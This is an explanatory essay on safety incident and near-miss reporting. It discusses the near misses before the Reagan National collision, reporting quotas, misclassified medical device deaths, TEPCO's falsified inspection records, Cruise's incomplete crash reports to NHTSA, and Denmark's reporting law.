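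Safety managers want near-miss reports because near misses are much more common than accidents. A shipping company that has one serious fire in ten years can't learn much about fires from its own accidents, but its crews may have put out dozens of small ones. Bhattacharya (2019), in *Hazard and Near-Miss Reporting*, gives two other reasons: people find near misses less threatening to discuss, and near misses can have the same underlying causes as accidents. The claim about causes matters most, and safety researchers have argued over it for decades.

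### Heinrich's ratio and the common-cause hypothesis

Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, published the best-known figures in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931). He wrote that for every accident that caused a major injury, 29 caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. Later researchers couldn't find the files behind these numbers. The figure of 300 is the most doubtful, because Heinrich worked largely from insurance claims and employers' records, which are poor sources of data on accidents that injured nobody.

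The *common-cause hypothesis* is the idea that near misses and accidents have the same causes, in roughly the same proportions. It can be true even if Heinrich's ratio is wrong. The ratio surely differs between ladders and forklifts, but a rotten rung can cause either a near miss or a death.

In *Accident versus near miss causation*, Wright and van der Schaaf (2004) used British railway incidents to test the hypothesis that near misses and accidents have similar causes. They compared near misses with events that caused damage and events that caused injury or death, and found significant differences for only 3 of 21 types of cause. This is only qualified support for the hypothesis, because a study with too few cases can miss real differences.

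Other evidence suggests that less serious events can be a poor guide to the risk of fatal ones. *Passenger-Mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (Barnett and Wang, 2000) found no sign that the major US airlines with more non-fatal accidents and incidents had a higher risk of passenger deaths. If anything, their risk was slightly lower. But fatal crashes are so rare that luck largely determines which airline has one. The 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people, is more instructive. In 2007, an independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, concluded that BP had mistaken its falling personal injury rate for evidence that it was controlling the risk of fires and explosions.

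These findings are compatible if the hypothesis holds within a type of accident but not across types. Suppose a chemical plant has 1,000 near misses a year. Of these, 980 are slips and trips, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing someone, and 20 are gas leaks, each with a 1 in 200 chance. If the plant halves the slips and trips, near misses fall by 49% and expected deaths by about 4%. If it halves the gas leaks instead, near misses fall by 1% and expected deaths by about 46%.

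A near miss is a good guide to a future accident when the same events, with slightly worse luck, would have caused that accident. Two aircraft passing 300 feet apart is one example. The total number of near misses at a site is much less useful to managers, because it mostly reflects the most common types of event.

### Close calls at Reagan National Airport

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided over the Potomac River as the jet came in to land on runway 33 at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people on both aircraft died. The helicopter was on Route 4, a charted path along the river's east bank with a maximum height of 200 feet.

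In March, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, issued an urgent report, *Deconflict Airplane and Helicopter Traffic* (2025). It calculated that a helicopter at 200 feet over the bank would have only about 75 feet of vertical separation from a jet on the normal descent to runway 33, and less if the helicopter flew farther out over the river. The helicopter was at about 278 feet when the collision happened.

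Radar and other tracking systems had been logging aircraft positions around the airport for years. After the collision, investigators obtained counts of how often helicopters and airplanes had come close to each other:

| Period | Distance between helicopter and airplane | Encounters |
|---|---|---|
| October 2021 to December 2024 | Less than 1 nautical mile (about 6,100 feet) laterally and less than 400 feet vertically | 15,214 |
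| October 2021 to December 2024 | Less than 1,500 feet laterally and less than 200 feet vertically | 85 |
| January 2018 to February 2025, Routes 1 and 4 only | 1,000 feet or less | 4,067 |
| January 2018 to February 2025, Routes 1 and 4 only | 500 feet or less | 348 |

The first two counts cover commercial airplanes, which made 944,179 takeoffs and landings in that period, or 62 for every encounter at the wider threshold. The other two counts come from *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026), the NTSB chair's testimony to Congress. Homendy gives the rate for the 348 encounters as 5.6 a month, which would be right for 62 months of data, but the dates span 86 months.

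Many of these encounters may not have been near misses. Helicopter pilots near the airport routinely told the controller that they could see an airplane and would keep clear of it, a procedure called *visual separation*. The NTSB's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), notes that position data don't show whether pilots were using visual separation. The radar track of a helicopter passing half a mile from a jet would look the same whether its pilot was watching that jet the whole time or watching the wrong one.

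The final report also counted what people had reported about close calls between airplanes and helicopters near the airport:

| Reporting system | Period | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots, voluntary | February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 |
| Controllers, voluntary | January 2011 to August 2023 | 26 |
| Controllers, mandatory | March 2013 to March 2024 | 90 |
| ASRS, voluntary | 1988 to 2024 | 33 |
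| Army near-miss reports | October 2019 to February 2025 | 0 |

Pilots filed about 18 reports a year. There were about 26 encounters a year at the narrower threshold in the first table and about 4,700 at the wider one. The number of reports was therefore 68% of the number of encounters at the narrower threshold and 0.4% at the wider one. Neither percentage is a capture rate, because nobody matched the reports with the radar tracks. (The number 85 appears in both tables by coincidence.)

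The Army's lack of reports is the clearest failure of reporting. According to Homendy, pilots in the helicopter's brigade filed no hazard reports in the year before the collision. Some of them may not have known there was anything to report. When a helicopter without its own collision-avoidance system set off an airliner's, only the airliner's crew got the warning, and the FAA had no established process for telling the helicopter's operator. One operator changed its procedures once it learned its helicopters had been setting off these warnings.

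Elsewhere, people had reported the danger and the FAA had not removed it. In 2013 a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area. Controllers at the airport formed a working group, which proposed moving or eliminating that part of Route 4 and repeated the proposal in later years. Its members recalled that senior management gave little explanation of why nothing changed. They also asked the FAA to mark collision "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, but the FAA refused because it used that term for hazards on the ground.

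The FAA also had software that scanned radar data for risky encounters and sent the worst to human reviewers. Between June 2022 and May 2025 it sent them 874 encounters from the area around the airport, and they classed none as a near midair collision. Homendy attributes this to subjective reviews that focused on whether anyone had broken a rule. The result is hard to accept, because the FAA's definition includes encounters at less than 500 feet in which a collision was possible. CBS News' *Near-daily warning signs about helicopters preceded D.C. midair collision, FAA data shows* counted 99 encounters within 500 feet in 2024 on the routes the Army helicopter was using.

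The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* gives the probable cause as the FAA's decision to put a helicopter route so close to a runway approach, its failure to review routes and available data regularly, and its failure to act on recommendations to reduce the risk. The probable cause also includes overreliance on visual separation, the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear of the jet, and the Army's failure to make pilots aware of altimeter errors. The NTSB recommended that the FAA define a close encounter objectively, publish a database of such encounters, and promptly tell everyone involved in one.

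More reports would probably have helped the Army, which knew very little about the problem. It is less clear that they would have helped the FAA, which already had the controllers' warnings and the radar data.

### When a near miss looks like a success

*Outcome bias* is the tendency to judge a decision by its outcome, even when that outcome was due to luck. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Dillon and Tinsley asked students and NASA staff and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had ended in success, a near miss or failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and much lower after a failure. In further experiments, participants who received information about earlier near misses were more likely to choose the riskier option than those who didn't, because the danger felt smaller to them.

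It isn't always irrational to feel safer after a near miss, since surviving a hazard is some evidence that the defences work. But it is often very weak evidence. If no collision happens in n encounters, the highest collision rate that is still compatible with the record, at 95% confidence, is roughly:

3 ÷ n

For the 15,214 encounters at Reagan National, the upper limit on the risk of collision is about 1 in 5,000 per encounter. With 4,700 encounters a year, a risk that high would mean almost one collision a year. A longer record without a collision would reduce this limit, provided that traffic and procedures had stayed much the same.

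People at the airport had come to rely on visual separation because it kept working, and each safe outcome gave them less reason to change what they did. According to Homendy, controllers expected helicopter pilots to keep clear, which made it harder to notice when one didn't. An Army instructor told investigators that he sometimes answered the controller before he had spotted the other aircraft, if he knew it was far away.

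The way people describe a near miss can affect how much risk is taken afterwards. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster avoided, and more precautions when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. Reporting that "the crew saw the traffic and passed safely" may therefore do less good than reporting how many seconds they had left, even if both are accurate.

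Close encounters at Reagan National attracted more attention after the collision. Fox 5 DC's *New NTSB report reveals details of near-miss at Reagan National Airport* describes the NTSB's investigation of an encounter on 1 May 2025, when an Army helicopter and an airliner came within 0.4 miles laterally and 200 feet vertically of each other. In the years before the collision, about 390 encounters a month met the wider threshold in the first table, as this one would have. Distance alone doesn't make those encounters equally dangerous, but few of them can have received nearly as much scrutiny.

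### Quotas for near-miss reports

Some companies try to get more near-miss reports by requiring a minimum number. According to Bhattacharya, many big oil companies expect the tankers they hire to report two to four near misses a month. The company he studied, which had more than 50 ships, required two or three near-miss reports per ship each month from 2015 to 2017. It also required 30 reports of hazards, meaning conditions that might cause harm. In 2017 it raised the hazard quota to 40 and offered a financial reward to the ship that reported the most.

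| Average per ship | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard reports | 222 | 518 | 971 |
| Near-miss reports | 28 | 30 | 32 |
| Incidents (actual harm or loss) | 5.6 | 5.2 | 3.6 |

The quota came to 24 to 36 near-miss reports per ship a year, and the average stayed in that range every year. It seems more likely that crews reported as many near misses as the company asked for than that each ship really had about 30. If crews were reporting to meet the quota, the totals couldn't have shown whether near misses were becoming more or less common.

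Bhattacharya found no significant relationship in any of the three years between the number of near misses a ship reported and the number of incidents it had. He concluded that more reporting under a quota doesn't lead to fewer incidents. The data don't quite establish that, because incidents per ship fell by about a third in 2017, when hazard reports nearly doubled. Bhattacharya couldn't identify a specific reason for the fall but suggested that newer ships might explain it. A ship may also report many near misses either because it has many or because its crew takes reporting seriously. His comparison can't easily separate these two effects, which could cancel out.

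He didn't measure the quality of the reports, but he gives one suggestive example. In a sample month on one ship, a single deck cadet filed all of the deck department's nearly 40 hazard reports, and the cadet's seniors filed none. Other studies he cites provide stronger evidence. In a study of offshore work, Lamvik and colleagues found that people had invented hazards to fill their quotas. The mandatory databases also contained complaints about spilled coffee and the lack of beef for dinner on Wednesdays, alongside reports of blocked emergency exits and injuries that needed medical treatment.

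People may also stop reporting once they have met a quota. Treating a high count as a bad sign can discourage reporting too. At one site that Bhattacharya describes, senior managers announced that many near-miss reports meant poor safety. The number of reports then fell, although the number of near misses probably didn't.

Each quarter, the shipping company sent its fleet the 8 to 10 near-miss reports it found most meaningful. In 2017 it received about 460 a quarter, so it passed on roughly 2% of them.

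## How accurate are the reports that are filed?

Nobody has an overall figure for the accuracy of incident reports, but researchers who check particular details find many errors, some of them about whether the patient died. A report can go wrong in four ways:

1. The reporter leaves a field blank, such as the date of the event.
2. The reporter describes the event correctly but puts it in the wrong category.
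3. The reporter misunderstands why the event happened.
4. The reporter knows the facts and deliberately leaves them out or changes them.

Blank fields are the easiest fault to find. *Safety reporting of Essure medical device*, a study of 4,994 reports from 2018 about a contraceptive implant, found that some lacked an event date, an event type or a description of what had happened. How much a blank matters depends on what the reports are used for. The missing dates in the study of late device reports, for example, would not affect a count of reports.

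The other faults take more work to find. Researchers can ask someone else to classify the same reports, compare the reports with the case record or instrument data, or compare a reporter's first account with the investigators' final one. Reclassifying is the easiest because it needs only the reports, but without other evidence it can't reveal that a report is false. If a nurse writes that a patient fell at noon when he fell at nine, everyone who classifies the report will record noon.

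### Agreement between coders

Researchers usually measure agreement between two coders with Cohen's kappa, the statistic they also use for people who review patients' records (1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance). Suppose two coders each read the same 100 reports and each call 30 of them serious:

| | Second coder: serious | Second coder: not serious |
|---|---|---|
| First coder: serious | 20 | 10 |
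| First coder: not serious | 10 | 60 |

They agree on 80 reports, and would have agreed on about 58 if each had picked 30 at random:

kappa = (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

The coders agreed on 80% of the reports overall, but on only 20 of the 40 that at least one of them called serious. A hospital that investigates only serious incidents would investigate a rather different set depending on which coder it employed.

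Percentage agreement is even more misleading when harm is rare. In *The incidence of avoidable healthcare-associated harm in prisons in England*, general practitioners who reviewed the same prisoners' records agreed 92.9% of the time about whether there had been avoidable harm, but kappa was only 0.12. They found harm so rarely that they would have agreed on about 92% of the records by chance. The same doctors agreed with the research team on 69% of a smaller set of 335 cases, but kappa was higher, at 0.37, because chance agreement was about 50%. The doctors often reported harm in cases where the team found poor care but no harm.

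Trained researchers can agree well on what type of incident a report describes. *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?* gives a kappa of 0.95 for the main type of incident in hospital investigations, and *A Comprehensive Overview of Medical Error in Hospitals* gives 0.73 for a mixture of incident reports, complaints and reviews of deaths. Severity seems harder to judge. *Getting the whole story* gives a kappa of 0.63 for the level of harm in patients' complaints, and *Prevalence and consequences of patient safety incidents in general practice* gives the same figure for incidents in Dutch general practice.

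Those figures come from small teams who had practised together, whereas on a ward the reporter usually chooses the severity. When researchers asked Korean nurses to use a standard American harm scale, Fleiss' kappa (a measure of agreement among more than two people) was 0.21 for how bad the harm was and 0.28 for how long it would last. *Differences in the perception of harm assessment among nurses* suggests that a lack of training was to blame. The nurses were answering a questionnaire, not reporting real incidents, but with agreement this low, one ward could easily record twice as many "severe" incidents as another just because different nurses filled in the forms.

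Judgements about whether anyone could have prevented the harm vary most. *What is preventable harm in healthcare?* found kappas from 0.23 to 0.95 across studies, partly because the studies defined "preventable" differently.

### Deaths filed as injuries or malfunctions

A report to MAUDE, the FDA's database of medical device problems, has a written description and a category (death, injury, malfunction or other). The FDA requires the reporter to choose "death" if the device may have contributed to a death, or if the cause of death is unknown.

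Lalani and colleagues (2021), in *Reporting of Death in US Food and Drug Administration Medical Device Adverse Event Reports*, checked the categories against the descriptions. They used software to search reports from the end of 1991 to April 2020 for terms such as "patient expired", and it flagged 290,141. Reporters had classified 151,145 of these as deaths. The researchers then read a random sample of 1,000 of the remaining reports, and found that the patient had died in 23% of them. Across all the remaining reports, that comes to about 31,552 deaths in the wrong category or in none. As a share of all the deaths:

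31,552 ÷ (151,145 + 31,552) ≈ 17%

Roughly one death in six was missing from the "death" category, the only category in which the FDA routinely reviews every report. If a surgeon describes a death fully and honestly but ticks "malfunction", FDA staff might never read the account.

Some of these reporters may have followed the rules, since a death from a known and unrelated cause doesn't have to be classified as "death". But the search couldn't find deaths that the reporter never mentioned, perhaps because the patient died after the report was filed.

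Reporters also classify events as deaths when the device was not to blame. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined roughly 950 MAUDE reports about devices that use artificial intelligence, and found only two classified as deaths (0.21%). Both concerned the same blood glucose monitor, and both descriptions said that the death had nothing to do with the device, so every death in the data was misclassified. Rare categories are always vulnerable to this, because even a very small share of the common events, if misfiled, can outnumber the real cases.

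Researchers can correct such errors if the description is good enough. *Revealing the hidden harms in end-of-life care* reviewed 1,000 reports about injected medicines and changed the severity category wherever it didn't reflect the harm described in the text. This requires reading every report, so large databases mostly rely on the categories as filed.

### Honest mistakes about causes

People often file a report on an incident before anyone knows its full effects. *Swedish national survey on MR safety compared with CT* notes that radiology staff usually can't follow patients over the long term, so their reports mostly describe immediate injuries. A burn that looks minor in the scanning room may need surgery a week later, when the patient is on another ward.

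Knowing the outcome also causes hindsight bias. Suppose a nurse needs four vials to make up a dose that usually takes one, and the patient collapses. Anyone writing the report that evening will see the four vials as an obvious warning. But if large doses are common on that ward, four vials may have looked normal at the time, and "failed to notice the warning" is a bad explanation of what happened.

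The categories on a form can make this worse. Say the nurse had picked up the wrong one of two nearly identical vials, and the form lists "procedure not followed", "poor communication", "equipment fault" and "other". She ticks "procedure not followed" because she was supposed to read the label. At the end of the year the hospital counts 60 such reports and sends its nurses on a course, while the pharmacy keeps buying the same vials. Every report was true, but the total drew attention to the nurses and away from the packaging. The FAA's reviewers of close encounters near Reagan National apparently had a similar bias, as they looked mainly for broken rules.

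Comparing first and final accounts can show how common these mistakes are. *Assessing the healthcare quality issues for digital incident reporting in Sweden* applied the same classification to the reporter's description of each health software problem and to the manufacturer's account after its investigation. It also compared whether each account pointed to human or technical factors. The manufacturer's account isn't necessarily the right one, because although a manufacturer may know its software much better than a nurse, it also has a reason to blame user error.

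### Tokyo Electric Power's inspection records

In July 2000, a former employee of an inspection company told the Japanese government that Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO), the country's largest electricity company, had falsified inspection records at its nuclear plants. The regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), took two years to make the matter public, according to the Government of Japan's *National Report of Japan for the Third Review Meeting* (2004). The events were about ten years old, and many of the records no longer existed.

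General Electric (GE), which had carried out much of the work, gave TEPCO a list of suspicious cases in 2002. TEPCO then compared its own documents with GE's English ones and interviewed about 70 people. TEPCO's *Report on the Investigation into Inspection and Maintenance Problems* (2002) concluded that it had acted improperly in 16 of 29 cases. Most involved cracks in the core shroud, a steel cylinder around the reactor core.

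In at least six of the 16 cases in TEPCO's *Cases where inappropriate actions were identified*, the English version of an inspection report mentioned cracks or signs of cracks that the Japanese version left out. After an anonymous tip brought government inspectors to one reactor in 1998, TEPCO asked for mentions of the cracks to be deleted from the English version too. Staff also used a metal plate to hide cracks from inspectors. At another reactor they repaired a cracked cooling pipe with clamps and painted the clamps black so that nobody would notice them.

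In five cases TEPCO eventually reported a crack but gave a false date for its discovery. It found the cracked cooling pipe in 1993 and reported it in 1999. A count of reported cracks would have included this one, but delays calculated from the dates TEPCO gave would have been badly wrong. The study of late reports about medical devices has the same weakness, since it relies on manufacturers to state when they learned of an event.

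The original allegations also contained a mistake. The government asked TEPCO about a set of Allen wrenches that a GE employee believed he had lost in one reactor at Fukushima Daiichi. Nearly a year and a half later, GE confirmed that the wrenches had been found in a different reactor.

A separate falsification came to light in autumn 2002. During leak tests in 1991 and 1992, staff had injected air into a reactor containment vessel to make it seem more airtight, while government inspectors were present. The vessel was reportedly losing 2% of its air a day, against a limit of 0.45%, and the injected air brought the reading down to 0.12%, according to Modern Power Systems' *Tepco manipulated test results*. Instrument data can reliably check a report only if the reporter can't tamper with what the instrument measures.

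NISA confirmed that inspection records had been falsified but found that the cracks posed no immediate danger. It issued a severe warning and ordered TEPCO to rebuild its quality assurance. It shut down the reactor for a year over the leak tests. It also required leak tests at TEPCO's other reactors, and by April 2003 all 17 were out of service. The company's chairman and president had already announced their resignations, and TEPCO dismissed one employee and punished eight others over the leak tests, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

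TEPCO argued that it wasn't necessarily right to blame the maintenance staff, who had followed long-established practice even when they felt something was wrong. The evidence mostly supports this argument, although it also suits the company, because the same things happened at three power stations over many years. NISA also accepted part of the responsibility. It had no clear criteria for an acceptable crack, and the penalties for companies were too low. The government later raised the maximum corporate penalty to 100 times that for an individual.

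The investigation was far from complete, perhaps because it started with GE's list. In 2007 TEPCO admitted falsifying technical data nearly 200 times between 1977 and 2002, according to Dawn's *Japan firm admits it falsified data at N-plants*. World Nuclear News' *Tepco admits further data falsification* (2007) adds that staff failed to record an emergency shutdown in 1992.

### Cruise's crash report

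On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The car ran over her and stopped. It did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise had to report the crash to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, within a day. The next morning, Cruise employees described the crash to the agency in a video call without mentioning the dragging. They tried to show a recording, but the part with the dragging didn't play because of technical difficulties. That afternoon Cruise filed its report. The form required a description of events before, during and after the crash, but Cruise left out the dragging. Cruise omitted it again from the follow-up report on 11 October and first included it on 3 November, according to NHTSA's *Consent Order* of September 2024.

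NHTSA had the full recording from the first day. The order states that Cruise supplied it before filing the written report, and the agency found the omission by watching it, according to SFist's *Feds Issue Consent Order to Cruise With $1.5 Million Penalty* (2024). The car's log was accurate, but for a month anyone who relied on the written reports would have missed the worst thing the car did. A study of completeness would have counted this crash as properly reported, because Cruise filed a report on time.

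NHTSA asserted that Cruise knew about the dragging when it filed both reports. Cruise paid a $1.5 million civil penalty and accepted at least two years of closer supervision. It also reviewed its other reports and amended four, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries, to add details of what its automated system had done. A hospital form can put too much weight on the individual, but a company reporting on its own product has an interest in describing what others did in the crash more fully than what the product did.

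Cruise also admitted to a criminal charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence a federal investigation. It agreed to a $500,000 fine and a three-year deferred prosecution, which means prosecutors can still pursue the charge if it breaks the agreement, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office (*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). The crash and its aftermath had already harmed the company much more than the fines. California suspended its licence for driverless cars, and Cruise lost most of its leadership and laid off about a quarter of its staff, Fortune (2024) reported.

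### Quick reports and later corrections

People should still report incidents before they are sure what caused them. A hospital that discovers a faulty pump needs to warn other wards that day, even if finding the cause takes a month. Reporters also remember an event best on the day it happens. They often can't explain it well, so a first report should probably concentrate on what they saw and let them mark the cause as unknown.

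NHTSA's rules for driverless cars follow this approach. Under the version in force in 2023, a company had to file a report within one day, update it on the tenth day, and send important new information by the fifteenth of the month after receiving it. Something a company learned on 1 October could wait until 15 November, which is acceptable for statistics but slow if the same fault could injure someone in the meantime.

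Having to file quickly is a good excuse for not knowing something, but not for leaving out what the reporter already knows. Cruise had the recording on the day of its first report and still had not corrected the omission by the ten-day deadline. TEPCO had six years to correct its account of the cooling pipe, and then gave a false date.

Someone also has to follow up and correct unfinished reports, starting with any that could turn out to involve a death. Busy ward staff have little reason to reopen a form once the patient has gone home, and if the report was anonymous, nobody can ask the reporter for more information. The organisation should keep the first version of each report as well as the corrected one so that it can measure how often its early reports are wrong.

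## Why do people not report, and what changes that?

People may not report an incident because they didn't recognise it, reporting takes time, they fear the consequences, they expect nothing to change, or their employer rewards a clean record. Most of the evidence about these reasons comes from surveys and interviews, where people can't describe incidents they never noticed. In the Australian study of medication errors, hospital staff hadn't detected most of the dangerous prescribing errors, so fear and lack of time can't explain why the undetected errors went unreported.

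*Attitudes and barriers to incident reporting* (Evans, Berry and colleagues, 2006), one of the more detailed surveys, also comes from Australia. At six hospitals, 186 doctors and 587 nurses answered an anonymous questionnaire about how often they reported 11 kinds of incident, how often they thought they should, and which of 19 possible reasons put them off reporting. The researchers didn't check these answers against the hospitals' files.

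### Failing to recognise an incident

Both professions said they reported falls most often and pressure sores least often. American hospitals' files show a similar pattern, so these self-reports seem fairly believable. This is partly because staff don't think every incident needs a report. Only 42% thought they should always report a drug error that never reached the patient. Among doctors, 81% thought they should always report it when a patient gets the wrong treatment, but only 57% thought so when a patient doesn't get a treatment they need.

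Doctors also knew less about the system than nurses did. Only 43% knew how to get the form, compared with 88% of nurses, and 38% weren't sure whose job it was to report, compared with 11%. Senior doctors were less likely than junior ones to have ever filed a report (58% against 85%), though some may have left reporting to their juniors.

What people consider worth reporting can also change over time. Kolomiiets cites a study by Gao and colleagues (2021) that modelled accidents and voluntary reports in US commercial aviation, using measured behaviour rather than self-report. It found that accidents "Granger-cause" reports, which means that past accidents help to predict the number of later reports, even when the forecast already uses past reports. This doesn't prove causation, but it suggests that an accident prompts people to report things they would otherwise have let pass. If so, reporting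 may become less complete during a long period without accidents.

### Time and forgetting

In the Australian survey, 54% of doctors and 44% of nurses said the form took too long, and nearly half of each group said they forgot to report when the ward was busy. Some may have chosen these answers because being busy is a more respectable reason than being afraid.

Long forms probably explain only part of the problem. In *Medication Errors in Secondary Care Hospitals in Kuwait*, 77% of staff had filed no incident report in the past year, but only 30% said that long or complex forms discouraged them. (Some of the 77% may have had nothing to report.)

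### Fear of blame

How many people admit to fear varies enormously. *Healthcare Professionals' Culture Toward Reporting Errors in the Oncology Setting* put similar statements to about 210 cancer care staff:

| Share who agreed | Australian doctors | Australian nurses | Cancer care staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| I never get any feedback | 58% | 62% | 34% |
| The form takes too long | 54% | 44% | 34% |
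| I am worried about legal action | 21% | 21% | 59% |
| I am worried about disciplinary action | 8% | 18% | 49% |
| I don't want to get into trouble | 11% | 19% | 61% |

The Australian reporting system gave reporters legal immunity, and the hospitals had used it for at least five years. Immunity may therefore explain the low level of fear. But the two groups differed in many other ways, and Evans and colleagues suspected that some people gave socially acceptable answers even though the questionnaire was anonymous. Fear of discipline was also among the main barriers in *Awareness of reporting practices and barriers to incident reporting among nurses*, a survey of 308 nurses in Jordan.

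People who say they fear punishment don't necessarily report less. *Practice, perceived barriers and motivating factors to medical-incident reporting* surveyed 158 health workers at a Ugandan hospital, and 65% agreed that punishment by the administration was a common barrier. Yet the study found no significant association between the barriers people perceived and whether they reported incidents. Fear of blame could still discourage reporting, because a fear that most of the staff share can't explain much of the difference between those who report and those who don't.

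Pilots describe similar worries. Many airlines have a *just culture* policy, under which they promise not to punish honest mistakes but still punish reckless or deliberate acts. In *Australian Flight Crews' Trust in Voluntary Reporting Systems and Just Culture Policies*, 54% of participants lacked confidence in their employer's policy and had withheld reports or reported selectively as a result. Their main reason was fear of reprisal. In Europe, where the law supports just culture, 33% of pilots in a comparable survey admitted to holding back safety information. Kolomiiets also cites interviews by Kioulepoglou and colleagues (2025) in which pilots in Greece described fear of blame, stigma and damage to their careers. Interviews like these are useful for finding out why people keep quiet, but not for estimating how many do.

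### Reports that seem to lead nowhere

Lack of feedback was the most common complaint in the Australian hospitals, but only about 30% of staff thought that reporting was unlikely to change anything. So at least 29% of doctors and 32% of nurses complained of getting no feedback without thinking that reporting was pointless.

The British pilots' union describes how that patience can run out. In BALPA's *The ‘Reporting Vicious Circle’*, pilots stop reporting because nothing changes, and the airline takes the lack of reports to mean that the risk is under control. The regulator has no evidence to the contrary and doesn't intervene, so pilots become even less willing to report. Pilots' opinion of regulators suggests that the first step is common. In a survey by the London School of Economics, only 23% thought that national aviation authorities managed safety reports well, according to International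 Airport Review's *Just how safe is Europe’s ‘ultra-safe’ aviation industry?*

### Pay, promotion and inspections

Employers can also discourage reporting without threatening anyone. On four chemical tankers belonging to two Chinese companies, crew members told a researcher who sailed with them that reporting a problem could reduce their safety bonus or performance pay. One captain said the company had often docked his salary. Managers on shore decided who could take promotion exams, and they judged crew partly by what the ship had reported. Crew members also worried about external inspectors, who could easily find a problem that had been written down and could detain the ship.

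The crews therefore managed what they reported. Officers often telephoned the manager first to ask whether to put something in writing. A ship that reported nothing also looked bad, so some officers reported trivial problems, such as an item that was about to expire. The companies told crews not to report a near miss that any ship in the fleet had already reported, which discouraged reports of recurring hazards. One company required two near-miss reports a month, and one chief officer said that when there were no near misses, the only way to meet the requirement was to make something up.

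These are self-reports from 55 interviews, but the researcher also saw some unsafe work go unreported. Sailors washed the inside of chemical tanks in ordinary yarn gloves, without protective equipment, while the air sometimes smelled of pesticide, and nobody reported it to shore.

Crews at two shipping companies were equally reluctant to report, even though most at one had long-term contracts and most at the other had short ones and so had more to lose. Both crews moved from ship to ship, so they had little reason to improve a ship they would soon leave. Evans and colleagues, however, found that 57% of contract nurses had ever filed a report, compared with 90% of permanent nurses, but only 14 agency nurses took part.

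### What hospitals have tried

The most promising results in hospitals come from sending someone to ask staff about incidents. Evans and colleagues cite an intensive care study in which facilitators promoted incident reporting on the wards, and this approach found more preventable adverse events than record review did. Other successful projects relied on regular reminders to staff. Evans and colleagues doubt that these gains would last, presumably because someone has to keep visiting the wards or reminding staff.

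General encouragement seems to do much less. Staff in the study by Jha and colleagues were also encouraged to report, but they still reported very few of the adverse drug events.

Reviews of the research are more useful for listing obstacles to reporting than for choosing between remedies. *Factors that influence the recognition, reporting and resolution of incidents*, a systematic review about medical devices, includes a survey of 120 American internists, of whom only 33% knew how to report an adverse event or near miss. *Experiences and Perceptions of Registered Nurses Who Work in Acute Care*, a scoping review, includes a survey of 1,380 nurses in Taiwan that linked a better reporting culture with more voluntary reporting. But both measures came from the nurses' own answers, and nurses who like their hospital may answer both questions more favorably.

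Shorter forms and better feedback are the obvious responses to what staff say, and both are easy enough to try without strong evidence. However, a shorter form gives investigators less information. A hospital could recover some of the missing detail by asking for a few lines at first and then telephoning the reporter, which also shows the reporter that somebody has read the report.

### Denmark's law of 2001

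In 1997 freedom of information law forced the Danish aviation regulator to reveal what was in its incident reports, which had been confidential. Airlines and other operators objected, and by 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level, according to *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a presentation by one of the regulator's directors.

Air traffic controllers also feared punishment for *losses of separation*, in which two aircraft come closer together than the rules allow. In 2000 the chairman of their association explained the problem on prime-time television. Parliament took an interest and changed the law unanimously the following year. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) describes the main rules:

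- Pilots, controllers, certified mechanics and certified airports must report listed kinds of incident, and the authorities can fine them if they don't.
- Someone who reports within 72 hours is safe from prosecution and discipline, unless the event was an accident or involved sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse.
- The reports are exempt from freedom of information requests, and anyone who breaches their confidentiality commits an offence.

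Naviair, which runs Danish air traffic control, received 980 reports in the first year after the law took effect, compared with 15 the year before, according to the Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004). Most of the new reports concerned less serious events such as technical faults, so the 65-fold increase exaggerates the effect on reporting of serious ones. Reports of losses of separation rose about threefold, from 15 to between 40 and 50. If the number of losses of separation was the same in both years, controllers had been reporting at most 30% to 38% of them before the law.

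Pilots' reports rose by more than 75%, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003). Some of that rise may have been a recovery from the 1997 drop. If reports were still at half their 1996 level when the law took effect, a 75% rise would have brought them back to only 88% of that level.

The increase lasted. The regulator received 3,617 reports from all groups in 2002 and an average of about 3,700 a year up to March 2007. Christensen also shows that reported runway incursions by private aircraft, in which an aircraft enters a runway when it shouldn't, fell from 52 in 2003 to 9 in 2006, after a safety campaign. Total reporting held steady over those years, so incursions themselves probably became less common.

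We can't credit all this to immunity, because Naviair made many other changes at the same time. It let controllers report electronically, set up a department with six investigators, and contacted each reporter when the report arrived and again when the analysis was finished. It also briefed controllers twice a year, replaying radar recordings where possible. The fall in reports after 1997 is better evidence about confidentiality, because the forced disclosure is the only change Christensen describes before reports halved.

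### Does immunity protect negligence?

Supporters of immunity argue that people stop reporting when their reports are used to punish them. Hudson writes in *Drawing the Line* that people may not report if they fear prosecution for negligence they have admitted. Moxon reported for FlightGlobal that Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, called the result a "don't get caught" culture. Punishing slips also does little to prevent them, because they are unintentional.

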